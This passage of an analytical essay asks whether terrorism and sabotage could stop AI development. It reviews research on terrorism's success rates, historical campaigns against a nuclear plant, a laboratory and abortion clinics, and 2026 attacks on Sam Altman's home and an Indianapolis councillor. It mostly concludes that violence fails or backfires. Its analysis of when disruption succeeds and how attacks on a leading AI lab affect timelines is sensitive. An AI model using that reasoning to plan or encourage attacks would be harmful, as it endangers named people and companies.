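The difference between the two kinds of group is less certain than it looks, because only two of the 28 groups achieved anything. Both were among the nine that mostly attacked military targets, but if the choice of target made no difference, both would still be among those nine by chance about one time in ten.

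The kind of demand may also matter. All three successes were among the eight demands for territory. No group succeeded in overturning a country's political system or destroying the country. Abrahms thinks the choice of target matters more than the kind of demand, but only three of the eight territorial demands came from groups that mostly attacked civilians, which is too few to settle the question. A demand to give up AI is not about territory, and a company that does nothing else may see it as a demand to stop existing.

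### Groups that came to an end

A list of groups active in 2001 leaves out any that had already won and stopped fighting. The security expert Bruce Schneier summarized Abrahms's article in *Why Terrorism Doesn't Work* (2007), and some of his readers questioned the sample. One complained that Abrahms had included the Real IRA, a small splinter group, instead of the much larger Provisional IRA. The reader also mentioned the IRA of 1919–21, which attacked military targets and won the Irish Free State.

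Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, avoided part of this problem by including groups that no longer existed. They examined 648 terrorist groups from 1968 to 2006, of which 268 ended during that time. Only 10% of those 268 ended because they had won. Another 43% reached a peaceful political settlement with the government, police or intelligence agencies ended 40%, and military force ended 7%.

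Ten per cent of 268 is about 27 groups, or 4% of all 648. This is why some writers say 10% of terrorist groups win and others say 4%. The lower figure may be slightly too low, because some of the groups still active in 2006 could have won later.

Both figures leave out groups that settled for part of what they wanted. If every settlement counted as a success, the rate would rise to about 22% of all 648 groups. That is surely too generous, since a group can settle by giving up most of its demands, but it shows how much the rate depends on the definition of success. Jones and Libicki also found that the largest groups achieve their goals more often and last longer than the smallest ones. A few people attacking a laboratory would therefore probably be less likely to achieve their goals than the average group.

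Another of Schneier's readers objected that people may turn to terrorism because their cause is already unlikely to succeed, in which case the low success rate reflects the causes and not the method. Answering this requires a comparison with similar groups that did not use terrorism. Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) makes this comparison among rebel groups in civil wars. Those that used terrorism did worse on the whole, although their wars lasted longer.

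In a passage that Gwern quotes, Abrahms similarly argues that governments concede less when guerrillas attack civilians as well as soldiers, citing his own research and an early version of Fortna's. These comparisons make it harder to attribute all of terrorism's failures to causes that would have failed anyway, but they can't rule that out, because rebels who are losing may turn to terrorism out of desperation.

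### Why governments refuse to concede

Abrahms explains the poor record with correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to this theory, people infer what someone wants from the effects of his actions. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter and concludes that she wanted quiet.

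People reason the same way about a bomb in a block of flats. It kills residents, spreads fear and makes people doubt that the government can protect them, so they conclude that the bombers wanted all of this. The bombers may be demanding only a change of policy, but the public believes that they want to destroy the whole society and that concessions would not satisfy them.

Russian opinion about Chechnya is Abrahms's most detailed example. From 1994 to 1996, Chechen guerrillas fought Russian forces inside Chechnya, and about 70% of Russians opposed the war. In August 1996, the Russian government accepted terms that gave Chechnya de facto independence. In September 1999, bombs in three Russian cities and districts killed 229 civilians in their homes, and most Russians blamed the Chechens.

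After the bombings, only 15% of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. Six months later, 73% wanted the army to advance into Chechnya and only 19% wanted peace talks. In a later poll, 71% still supported the idea of trading land for peace, but many no longer trusted the Chechens to keep such a bargain. They most often gave terrorism as the reason. This fits the theory well, since Russians were still interested in the bargain itself.

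Nobody has definitively established who planted the bombs, but the theory depends only on whom the public blamed. A bigger problem is that the polls may reflect what Vladimir Putin was telling Russians as well as the bombings. Putin, who soon succeeded Boris Yeltsin as president, said that Chechen independence no longer mattered and began calling the Chechens simply "terrorists".

Abrahms gives a similar account of the attacks of September 2001. Al-Qaida had demanded specific changes in American policy in the Muslim world, but many Americans paid little attention to these demands and concluded that the group wanted to destroy their society.

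People who misunderstand terrorists' demands might concede more once they understood them, but not if they punish terrorists on principle, as *Terrorism is bad actually* argues they do. One of Schneier's readers thought the misunderstanding was useful, because terrorism would succeed more often if people responded to a massacre by reading the killers' policy statements.

### Campaigns that seem to have worked

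Robert Pape, another political scientist, judged suicide attacks to be much more effective. Of the 11 campaigns he counted between 1980 and 2003, six coincided with significant policy changes by the government under attack. He concluded that suicide terrorism had spread because terrorists had learned that it works.

Abrahms objects that ten of the 11 campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, six of them against Israel alone. He also thinks Pape counted small concessions as victories. For example, Pape counted Israel's withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% over the same period. All the groups that won in Pape's sample mostly attacked military targets.

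Much of this dispute is about what counts as success. Abrahms asks whether a group achieved its main aims, while Pape asks whether it gained anything significant. A government could release a prisoner or withdraw from a town and still refuse the group's main demands. But someone deciding whether to attack may settle for less than Abrahms requires, and so may find Pape's figures encouraging.

Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) is harder to reconcile with Abrahms's theory. Thomas found that governments in African civil wars were more willing to negotiate with rebels who committed more terrorist attacks, and made more concessions to them. Her findings and Fortna's can both be true if terrorism helps rebels get negotiations but not win the war. However, rebels can offer to stop fighting in exchange for concessions. A handful of people who attack a company have much less to offer,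 and the police are likely to arrest them before anyone has to negotiate.

Terrorism often wins attention. Abrahms left attention and international support out of his count because he was studying policy change, but he accepts that terrorists often gain both. He cites the Palestinian groups whose attacks after the 1967 war put their cause on the international agenda. An opponent of AI who mainly wanted people to discuss its dangers might consider an attack a success even if no company changed its plans.

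Gwern thinks people also overestimate terrorism's effectiveness because its successes are easier to remember than its failures. People often cite the American Revolution as an example of successful irregular warfare, but they seldom mention the many failed revolts in the British Empire, or Shays' Rebellion and the Whiskey Rebellion in the United States.

### Peaceful campaigns and violent ones

If terrorism fails, an opponent may ask whether peaceful methods work better. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires*, the nonviolent campaigns were significantly more likely to succeed, particularly in democracies. *Histories of Violence* (Lau 2021), an interview with Chenoweth, says they were twice as likely to succeed.

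This research is only a rough guide to campaigns about AI. The movements it covers wanted to overthrow a government or win independence, and success meant reaching that goal. Persuading a parliament to restrict one technology is a much narrower aim. Chenoweth and Stephan also count guerrilla wars as violent campaigns, so their comparison does not isolate terrorism. People may also take up arms where a government has already crushed peaceful protest, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Abrahms reports that the advantage of nonviolence remains after statistical adjustment for differences in tactics, but researchers can adjust only for those they have measured.

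Alexei Anisin criticized these findings in a 2020 article that set out to debunk the "myths" of civil resistance. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, a reply to him, rejects some of his judgments but credits him with several valuable points.

The more relevant question for AI may be what happens to a mostly peaceful movement when a few of its supporters turn violent. Chenoweth (2023) reviewed the evidence in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* and concluded that organised armed violence appears to reduce such a movement's chances of success. The effects of unarmed collective violence are less clear.

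This strengthens the argument that an abolitionist should campaign instead of attacking. In the earlier example, somebody finishes an AI with probability 0.8, and a peaceful campaign with a one-in-ten chance of winning a lasting ban reduces this to 0.72. Suppose that another abolitionist attacks one of the teams, with a one-in-four chance of success, and that the attack halves the campaign's chance of winning the ban. The probability that somebody finishes is then about 0.74, so the attack makes things worse by the abolitionists' own standards. The halving is an invented figure, but Chenoweth's review suggests that attacks do lower a campaign's chances.

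### Experiments on protest

Laboratory experiments can control for more factors than historical comparisons can. In 2021, Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read news articles about real or hypothetical protests and then said how favourably they viewed the protesters' cause. Reading about nonviolent protest increased support by *d* = 0.25. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, so a value of 0.25 means that the average person in the more supportive group is more favourable than about 60% of the people in the other.

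For violent protest, the result was *d* = −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), so these experiments do not show that violence either wins people over or puts them off.

A commenter in an online discussion about violence and AI called such experiments naive. People naturally dislike groups that a news article describes as violent, the commenter argued, but a successful violent organisation can intimidate people into not describing it that way, or turn their anger against its opponents. This may well be true of a powerful movement that controls a city or has friends in government, but it is much less plausible for a lone attacker or a small group, whom newspapers can condemn without fear.

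The commenter also suspected publication bias, arguing that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve one. That may be a problem for research on protest, but scholars have published work concluding that terrorism is effective. According to Abrahms (2012), political scientists around the turn of the century maintained that terrorism often leads to major concessions, before opinion swung back. And in experiments on American citizens, members of civic organisations and officials, researchers found that violent protests drew disapproval but also made people more responsive to the protesters' demands.

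People may also act differently outside a laboratory than they say they would inside it, so *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review, sets aside laboratory experiments and focuses on studies that use the weather. Rain often stops protests, and nobody can choose where it falls. Researchers can therefore compare places that had unexpected rain on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry, almost as if protests had been assigned at random.

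Omar Wasow used this method to study violent protests in the 1960s civil rights era and found that they significantly backfired. The reviewer rated his evidence medium quality. In the studies of peaceful protest, the protesters' side gained votes on average. When the reviewer added Wasow's result, the average became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One would expect this if peaceful protests help their side and violent ones hurt it, but a single study of violence can't establish that.

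The weather method can also give false results. In a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, researchers checked the method on nine periods other than the protests, and in six of them rain also seemed to affect the vote. The reviewer therefore excluded the study. The reviewer disclosed donating to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI, and would advise against violence whatever the studies found.

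### What terrorists may want instead

Gwern argues from terrorism's poor record that terrorists do not care mainly about their political goals. If they did, they would notice that their methods were failing and change them. Abrahms (2008), whom Gwern quotes in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, lists seven habits that make little sense for people who want political results. For example, terrorist groups reject compromises that would give them much of what they demand, and fight rival groups with the same political programme more than their common enemy. Most attacks are anonymous, so a government willing to make concessions would not know which group to make them to. Groups also refuse to disband when they keep failing, or even when their grievance has disappeared.

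Gwern's explanation, that people join terrorist groups mainly for company and status, rests largely on studies of recruitment. In a Turkish sample of 1,100 terrorists, members were ten times as likely to say they had joined because of friends in the group as because of ideology. In another sample of about 172 Islamist militants, nearly two-thirds had joined with a small group of friends or had a longtime friend who was already a member.

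Gwern also retells a Fatah general's story about Black September, a Palestinian unit that Fatah wanted to dissolve in 1973. Fatah's leaders introduced its members to about a hundred young women and offered money, a flat and a nonviolent job to those who married. The general said that all the men fell in love, married and settled down, and afterwards refused missions abroad for fear of losing their families. If he was telling the truth, even the most dedicated members cared more about their new lives than about the cause. But the story rests on the general's word alone, and he helped devise the plan.

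Gwern adds in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that most terrorists are also bad at causing harm. Only 35% of attacks in one large database injured anyone. Gwern accepts that stupidity or fanaticism could explain why one group works against its own interests, but thinks a failure shared by nearly all groups needs a more general explanation. Gwern's explanation is that their members are not trying very hard to achieve their stated aims.

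This inference is weaker than the evidence about recruitment. Most people who go on diets also fail, and we do not usually conclude that they never wanted to lose weight. Nearly all terrorist groups could fail because they face similar difficulties to one another. They must act in secret, they lose experienced members to the police and they can seldom learn openly from their mistakes. Joining through friends does not prove that someone lacks political goals either, since many members of political parties joined that way too. Gwern's explanation also works much better for groups than for people who act entirely alone. Gwern considers such people very rare and thinks that causes such as mental illness can explain them.

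Even so, the evidence casts doubt on the sceptical argument's assumption that every attacker first compares an attack with the alternatives. A success rate of 7% will not put off someone who joined a group for companionship, and he may not care much which cause it supports. In that case, the risk to AI developers would depend less on the quality of the arguments against AI than on whether violent groups form around the issue.

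### Rare success and repeated attacks

The studies support the premise that terrorism rarely forces a government to change its policy. They offer much less support for the claim that sabotage fails, because Abrahms measured only the political result of attacks, not the damage they did.

Attacks can be common even if they almost never succeed. The database that Gwern uses contains more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004, or over 500 a year. The groups in Abrahms's sample had on average been active since 1978, so most had kept going through decades of failure. Some may have stayed together for company, as Gwern believes, while others may have expected to win.

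Pape described terrorists as the members of their societies "who are the most optimistic about the usefulness of violence". Terrorism's poor record may therefore not deter them, because the people who attack are the ones who most overestimate their chances. If a million people feared an AI project and 999,990 of them correctly concluded that an attack would be useless, the other ten might still attack.

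If attacks on AI developers stay rare, it will probably be because attackers would have to give up their comforts, their families and perhaps their lives. Gwern points out that this is why people with strong political hatreds hardly ever act on them. This supports the sceptic's conclusion better than terrorism's failure rate does, since it also deters people who expect to succeed. But it limits only the proportion of people who attack. If ten times as many people came to fear AI, the same proportion would produce ten times as many attackers, even if their chances of success had not improved.

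An attack can do terrible harm even if it fails politically. Al-Qaida's attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, yet by Abrahms's count the group had made limited progress on one of its four objectives and none on the other three.

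## Violence meant to stop a technology

Someone who wants to stop a technology may not need to change government policy, which is the measure Abrahms and most other scholars of terrorism use to judge whether terrorism succeeds. He could disrupt a project by frightening its engineers into resigning.

Abrahms's explanation for terrorism's failures also matters less here, because an attacker who only wants to wreck a machine can succeed even if everyone misunderstands his reasons. Public anger still hurts him by bringing more police and tougher laws, and it may make a government determined to protect the project.

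Disruption can also fail because the work moves elsewhere. If attacks on one site prevent 100 units of work there and other sites take on 65 of them, the attacker has stopped only 35, however bad the damage looks at the site itself. Judging whether an attack worked therefore requires knowing how much of the activity continued at other sites, as well as what happened at the one attacked.

### A nuclear plant that never opened

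The Spanish electricity company Iberduero began building a nuclear power plant at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast, in 1972, when Spain was still a dictatorship. According to *El abrazo del oso* (López Romo, 2025), the company had no municipal building licence, and the site was only 20 kilometres from greater Bilbao. In August 1976, more than 30,000 people, by newspaper counts, joined the first large march against the plant.

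ETA, the armed group that fought for Basque independence, set off its first bomb at the Lemóniz nuclear plant in June 1977. By the end of 1982 it had carried out 246 attacks in its campaign against the plant, killing five people, injuring 14 and causing direct losses of 2.1 billion pesetas. Independence remained its main aim, and in 1960 it had suggested that nuclear power could make the Basque Country self-sufficient in energy.

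Bombs killed three workers at the plant in 1978 and 1979. In January 1981 ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, and gave Iberduero a week to start demolishing the plant. ETA then murdered him. The Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia, a Basque encyclopedia, describes the protest that followed as the first general strike against ETA. Iberduero suspended work and waited for the Basque parliament to decide what to do.

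The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported in May 1982 that the plant was practically finished when work stopped, and that threats had kept employees away. ETA shot dead Ryan's successor, Ángel Pascual, on 5 May, the day a Basque public company was officially created to take over the plant, which never opened.

The murders seem at first to have backfired as coercion. José María Benegas, the leader of the Basque Socialists, had said in 1979 that work at Lemóniz should stop. Fundación Disenso (2025), a think tank tied to the right-wing party Vox, quotes him telling the Basque parliament after the murders that stopping it would mean giving in to blackmail. Felipe González, who led the Socialists nationally, took the same view. But he later became prime minister, and in 1984 his government froze the project for good.

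The government had other reasons to do this. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History*, it cancelled five of the seven reactors then under construction in Spain. Three of the five were outside the Basque Country. Spain was also one of several countries that reconsidered nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The programme it cut back had been very ambitious. The plan under Franco was for reactors to supply nearly half of the country's electricity within 15 years, according to *¿España nuclearizada?*, a history of the Spanish nuclear industry. The Socialists had also already promised a moratorium in their election programme, according to López Romo.

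Some accounts credit peaceful protesters. The Global Nonviolent Action Database treats Lemóniz as a citizens' campaign that ETA later joined. *Controversia nuclear en España* takes a middle position, in which ETA's involvement and Spain's transition to democracy both reinforced the decision to stop nuclear projects across the country.

The most plausible explanation is that ETA stopped the plant when it was nearly ready, and a change of government then made the stoppage permanent. The moratorium applied to reactors still under construction, so it might have come too late if Iberduero had been able to open the plant in 1981 or 1982. The delay therefore probably helped ETA a great deal, but only because a government with its own reasons for cancelling reactors took office before work could resume. ETA could not have counted on this when it began bombing the site in 1977.

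Spain continued to use nuclear power. Two of the seven reactors survived the moratorium, and older ones kept running. Opponents had stopped another Basque plant without violence. At Deba, a local commission and the nearby town councils prevented Iberduero from starting construction.

The violence badly damaged the anti-nuclear movement. Former activists told López Romo that colleagues had left and that people at meetings booed anyone who questioned the use of force or asked for a referendum. The movement's organisations never publicly criticised ETA, and some published death notices honouring ETA members who had died attacking the plant or the company. After Ryan's murder, Javier Olaverri, an anti-nuclear member of the Basque parliament, said that opponents of nuclear power had never been in a worse position to defend their ideas.

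López Romo thinks ETA's murders also reduced attendance at demonstrations. They probably did, but attendance had already fallen a long way before Ryan's death. Newspapers reported 150,000 people at a march in Bilbao in July 1977 and 60,000 at another in April 1979, but only about 10,000 at the largest demonstration of 1980. Protests of all kinds were becoming smaller in Spain by then.

The movement had not won over the whole public either. In a 1981 poll, 37% of respondents in the Basque Country wanted to stop Lemóniz permanently and another 37% would let it run, most of them on conditions such as Basque public control. The rest did not know or did not answer. ETA's supporters nevertheless celebrated the closure as a victory for armed struggle, and López Romo thinks it convinced them that violence worked. Electricity customers paid for the closure through a surcharge on their bills. La Marea's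 *España aún debe más de 184 millones de euros por la moratoria* (2015) puts the compensation for all the cancelled reactors at about €4.4 billion, which Spain was still paying 30 years later.

### A laboratory that lost its backers and survived

Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS) tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies at a centre in Cambridgeshire, England. Three British activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999 to close HLS down. One of them, Gregg Avery, said the campaign had a hard core of about ten people.

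The campaigners pressured HLS's staff and companies that did business with it. Much of this was ordinary protest, but some activists sent hoax bombs, falsely accused people of child abuse and set fire to employees' cars. In 2001 attackers beat the managing director outside his home. Avery denied that SHAC was behind the violence and blamed the Animal Liberation Front, which had some of the same supporters. The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon* reports that the campaign targeted more than 40 companies and cost £12.6 million in damage and security.

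For several years, SHAC's campaign seemed to succeed in disrupting HLS. Faunalytics' *Learning From A Landmark Animal Rights Campaign*, which summarises a case study by the Social Change Lab, reports that the banks HSBC and Merrill Lynch cut their ties with HLS, and that the New York Stock Exchange delayed listing its shares for 15 months. The banks could leave easily because HLS was only one of their many clients. HLS's share price also dropped sharply between 2000 and 2004, though SHAC was perhaps not the only cause.

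HLS did not have that choice, and the British government did not want to lose the centre. The government spent more than £1 million protecting it, and Parliament changed the law to deal with the campaign's methods. In 2007, police in several European countries arrested 32 people. Dolgin reports in *Animal rights activists jailed* that a court sentenced seven activists to between four and 11 years in prison. American courts also jailed six members of SHAC's US branch. SHAC gave up in 2014 and blamed government repression.

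Animal testing continued at HLS, which had a turnover of £73 million in 2012 but made hardly any profit. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *British Arrest Animal Rights Activists* says the company moved to the United States because of the attacks. According to the Independent, it listed its shares there temporarily to hide its investors' names until British law changed. Even if HLS had closed, drug companies would still have needed the tests and could have paid another laboratory to do them.

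SHAC failed in its aim of closing HLS, although it cost its opponents a lot for a campaign with ten organisers. SHAC called the campaign the most effective that grassroots animal rights activists had ever run. The Social Change Lab's case study also found that a few people's violence led some of the public to see the whole organisation as terrorist, although much of what its supporters did was peaceful. The new laws applied to later animal rights campaigners too, including those who had never threatened anyone.

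### Abortion clinics and the counties next door

Attacks on American abortion clinics are the best case for measuring disruption, because there were many of them and researchers have data on abortion as a whole. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010) counts more than 300 arsons, bombings, chemical attacks and murders between 1973 and 2003. The attackers wanted to end abortion, so there is little doubt about what would have counted as success.

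Jacobson and Royer compared abortion services in each attacked county before and after its first attack, using other counties to account for national trends. The number of providers per woman of childbearing age fell by 6–9% and the abortion rate fell by 8–9%, and these reductions lasted for years. Judging by these counties alone, the violence appears to have partly worked.

Jacobson and Royer found that about seven months after an attack, births to women living in the attacked county rose by only about 1%, and the increase lasted five months. Births would have risen sharply if the attacks had prevented all the missing abortions. The 140 attacked counties had fewer than 6,000 additional births, compared with 46,000 to 70,000 fewer abortions in the year after an attack. Only about one in ten women who did not have an abortion in the attacked county gave birth instead.

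Most of the other women seem to have travelled for an abortion. In counties within 50 miles of an attack, abortions outside hospitals rose by enough to make up for about 65% of the fall in the attacked county. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be 100%. Either way, the attacks mainly changed where women had abortions. Travelling was harder for women with few other providers nearby, and births rose most in counties where providers were already scarce.

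Some of the local fall came from fear. If closed buildings were the only problem, abortions would be expected to fall more where the attack had caused more expensive damage, but they did not. In a 2005 survey, 23% of clinics said that at least one staff member had resigned that year because of violence, harassment or intimidation. But the number of clinics in the largest size group hardly declined. Jacobson and Royer suggest that these clinics could afford repairs and extra security, often because they belonged to a national chain.

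The study may miss a wider effect. The number of abortion providers per woman fell by more than 40% nationally from its peak, and some researchers suspect that murders of doctors contributed. Jacobson and Royer admit that if an attack in one state frightened doctors in all the others, a comparison between counties would not detect it. Their finding that abortions rose in neighbouring counties makes a strong nationwide effect less likely but does not rule it out.

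The violence also helped the attackers' opponents by leading Congress, in 1994, to make it a federal crime to block access to clinics. That protection has since weakened. According to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*, President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the law, and the Justice Department announced that it would use the law to protect abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances". How much violence harms a cause therefore depends partly on who is in government.

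### Phone masts and a false theory

In the spring of 2020, arsonists in Britain and several other European countries set fire to mobile phone masts. Many falsely believed that 5G, then the newest kind of mobile network, caused or spread Covid-19. They burned dozens of masts in Britain, some of which had no 5G equipment, and other people threatened telephone engineers in the street.

The operators repaired the masts and kept building the network. A phone company has thousands of masts, so losing one usually means a poor signal in one area for a while. The pandemic also made construction harder in 2020, and that summer the British government ordered operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks. That order was unrelated to the arson and probably slowed 5G more than all the fires did.

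The fires are weak evidence about what a determined campaign could do, because most had no organisation behind them and no clear demand. They made it harder for people with ordinary objections to a mast, such as its appearance, to get a fair hearing.

### When disruption works

ETA had several advantages that the other attackers lacked. Lemóniz was a single huge project that nobody could move, and it could not earn money until it was finished. Spain could get its electricity elsewhere, so the government could give up the plant without accepting power cuts. Politicians were already divided over nuclear power.

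Substitutes can affect an attack in two ways. The attack achieves little if somebody else can do the same work. But if something different meets people's needs, a government finds it easier to abandon the project. Women who wanted an abortion could seldom accept anything else, so they looked for another clinic.

The number of providers also matters. Before 2009, no murder of an abortion provider had permanently closed a clinic, perhaps because the clinics employed several doctors. In 2009, an anti-abortion activist murdered George Tiller, the only abortion provider in Wichita, Kansas, and Tiller's family closed his clinic.

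We cannot estimate from four cases how often disruption succeeds. People remember Lemóniz because the plant never opened, and they have probably forgotten many attacks on building sites and laboratories that changed nothing. ETA was also much larger and deadlier than any group that has attacked a technology for its own sake. López Romo attributes 340 murders between 1976 and 1982 to ETA and its smaller allies, and most of them had nothing to do with the plant.

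### If one AI developer stops

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, has few of the features that made Lemóniz vulnerable. Several companies in the United States and China are building such systems with similar methods. A company can keep copies of its software in many places, whereas a half-built reactor can't be moved. Engineers who are afraid to work for one developer can join another.

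An attack on the leading AI developer delays a system's arrival by the time the leader loses or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of the next developer and an attack sets it back a year. The second developer then finishes the system four months after the leader would have. If the lead is only one month, the delay is one month.

An abolitionist would therefore gain very little from even a devastating attack if the race is close. He may also dislike the new leader more than the old one, especially if it takes fewer precautions. A rival builder has more to gain because he wants to change who wins, but he benefits only if his favourite is second. Otherwise, he risks prison to put another competitor in the lead.

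The example assumes that the other developers carry on as before. They might speed up by hiring the victim's staff and taking over its customers. They might also slow down, if they had been copying the leader's discoveries or if the attack frightened people throughout the industry. The clinic study suggests that fear stays mostly local, but it may spread further in AI. Attackers often ignored a doctor in the next county, while AI researchers at different companies know one another and may all feel targeted.

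Political support for AI might also weaken if voters turned against it, or if the companies ran out of money and needed the state to rescue them. For now, governments want AI for its economic and military uses, and a government that fears falling behind another country has a strong reason to protect its developers, as Britain protected HLS. Even if support weakened, an attack could make a ban harder to pass. Benegas had wanted to stop Lemóniz, but after the murders he felt he could not say so.

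Even a ban won by peaceful campaigning may only move the activity elsewhere. Jacobson and Royer point out that laws requiring parents' involvement in a minor's abortion had much the same effect as the attacks on clinics. Abortions fell by 15–25% in the states that passed such laws, but births hardly increased, because many of the young women went to a neighbouring state. A ban on frontier AI in one country could similarly send researchers and investors to another. Peaceful campaigners avoid the harm that violence does to their cause, but they still need an agreement covering every country able to build such systems.

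## Attacks on AI companies, staff and data centres since 2025

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired more than a dozen shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a new data centre. Four days later, according to prosecutors, a man who had written about human extinction threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attackers seem to have had very different aims.

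### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

The fullest public account of the San Francisco attack is an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). The agent wrote it to persuade a judge that there were grounds for an arrest. It contains only the facts needed for that purpose and nothing from the defence.

Villalobos states that at about 3.37 am on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Almost an hour and a half later he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. He injured nobody. The complaint calls the victims "Victim-1" and "Company-1", but Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov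 cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI both confirmed they were the targets.

Moreno-Gama was carrying a three-part document. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to run or fund AI companies. He added that if he was going to advocate such crimes, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a sign from God and redeem himself. On the same day, Moreno-Gama emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college. He also asked others to join his movement, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026).

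If the document is genuine, its writer was an abolitionist, and his aim was closest to coercion. Killing one chief executive would not have stopped OpenAI's engineers or those at other companies. The attack could have slowed AI only if it had frightened other executives into giving up or inspired more people to attack them.

He had been writing about AI for some time. SFist's *Two Arrested In Shooting Near Sam Altman’s Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) describes several online essays attributed to him, including "A Eulogy for Man". He wrote that many technology leaders "lack strong morals", and cited Elon Musk's warnings about AI and allegations against Altman.

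*The New Yorker* published a long, critical article about Altman on 6 April, and some news reports noted how soon the attack followed. The article probably did not prompt the attack. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, so he had probably decided to travel from Texas before he could have read the article.

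### The case against Moreno-Gama

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to damage property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) calls the firearm a "gun", but the law he is accused of breaking also counts incendiary devices as firearms. California prosecutors also charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Officials had not said whether Altman was at home. The state charges could bring 19 years to life, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), which reports that he pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May.

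His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's mental illness to win a billionaire's support. WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026) also reports that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that she would have brought the same charges if the victim had been any average San Franciscan. Attempted murder depends on what the attacker intended, even if a burnt gate alone sounds like a property crime. The document is strong evidence of that intent unless his illness changes how a court reads it.

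Ward said in July that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution, but that Ward was not asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

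Some reports went further than the prosecutors about terrorism. In the official announcement, US attorney Craig Missakian said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Newsmax quotes him without that condition, and Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* said federal authorities were already labelling it domestic terrorism. Neither federal charge is a terrorism charge. The document's threats were against company executives and investors, so they might not meet Missakian's test, which is about governments.

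Moreno-Gama may also have had help. In June, Maxwell reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. They thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call alone is weak evidence, since a friend could have made it without knowing why he was in the city.

Ward's account fits Gwern's suggestion that mental illness can explain attackers who act entirely alone. But illness does not explain why the attacker chose Altman. The attacker's fear of AI could have determined the target even if he would never have attacked anyone while well. Ward says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. The sceptical argument relies on a careful weighing of alternatives, so it is not much use for predicting what someone in a psychosis will do.

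### Gunfire two nights later

Early on Sunday 12 April, San Francisco police responded to a report of possible shots near Altman's home. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) says officers traced a car that had driven past a residence around that time, detained a man and a woman, and seized three guns. SFist reports that a passenger fired a single round.

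The shot fired near Sam Altman's home two days after the firebomb probably does not belong on a list of attacks on AI, although the timing made it look like a second attempt on him. An OpenAI spokesperson says in Fox News' *Two arrested in possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his home. OpenAI had no obvious reason to play down a real attack on its chief executive. The police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, or firing a gun carelessly.

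### Shots at a councillor's home in Indianapolis

Ron Gibson represents an Indianapolis district where the company Metrobloks wanted to build a data centre costing about $500 million. Data centres house the computers that run AI systems. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood, had protested against the plan for months. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* reports that industry had already polluted the area, in one case with lead, and that local organisers feared the data centre would set the neighbourhood back again. Metrobloks replied that it had studied the noise and had a plan for managing the soil. It also promised jobs and tax revenue.

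On 1 April, the city's development commission approved the rezoning the project needed. Gibson spoke in favour, arguing that the land had been empty for years. Five days later, at about 12.45 am, someone shot at his house while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026) reports that about 13 rounds hit the house and that a note under the doormat read "no data centers". WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* says Gibson counted at least 15 rounds. The bullets broke the outer glass door and went through the front door, but hit nobody.

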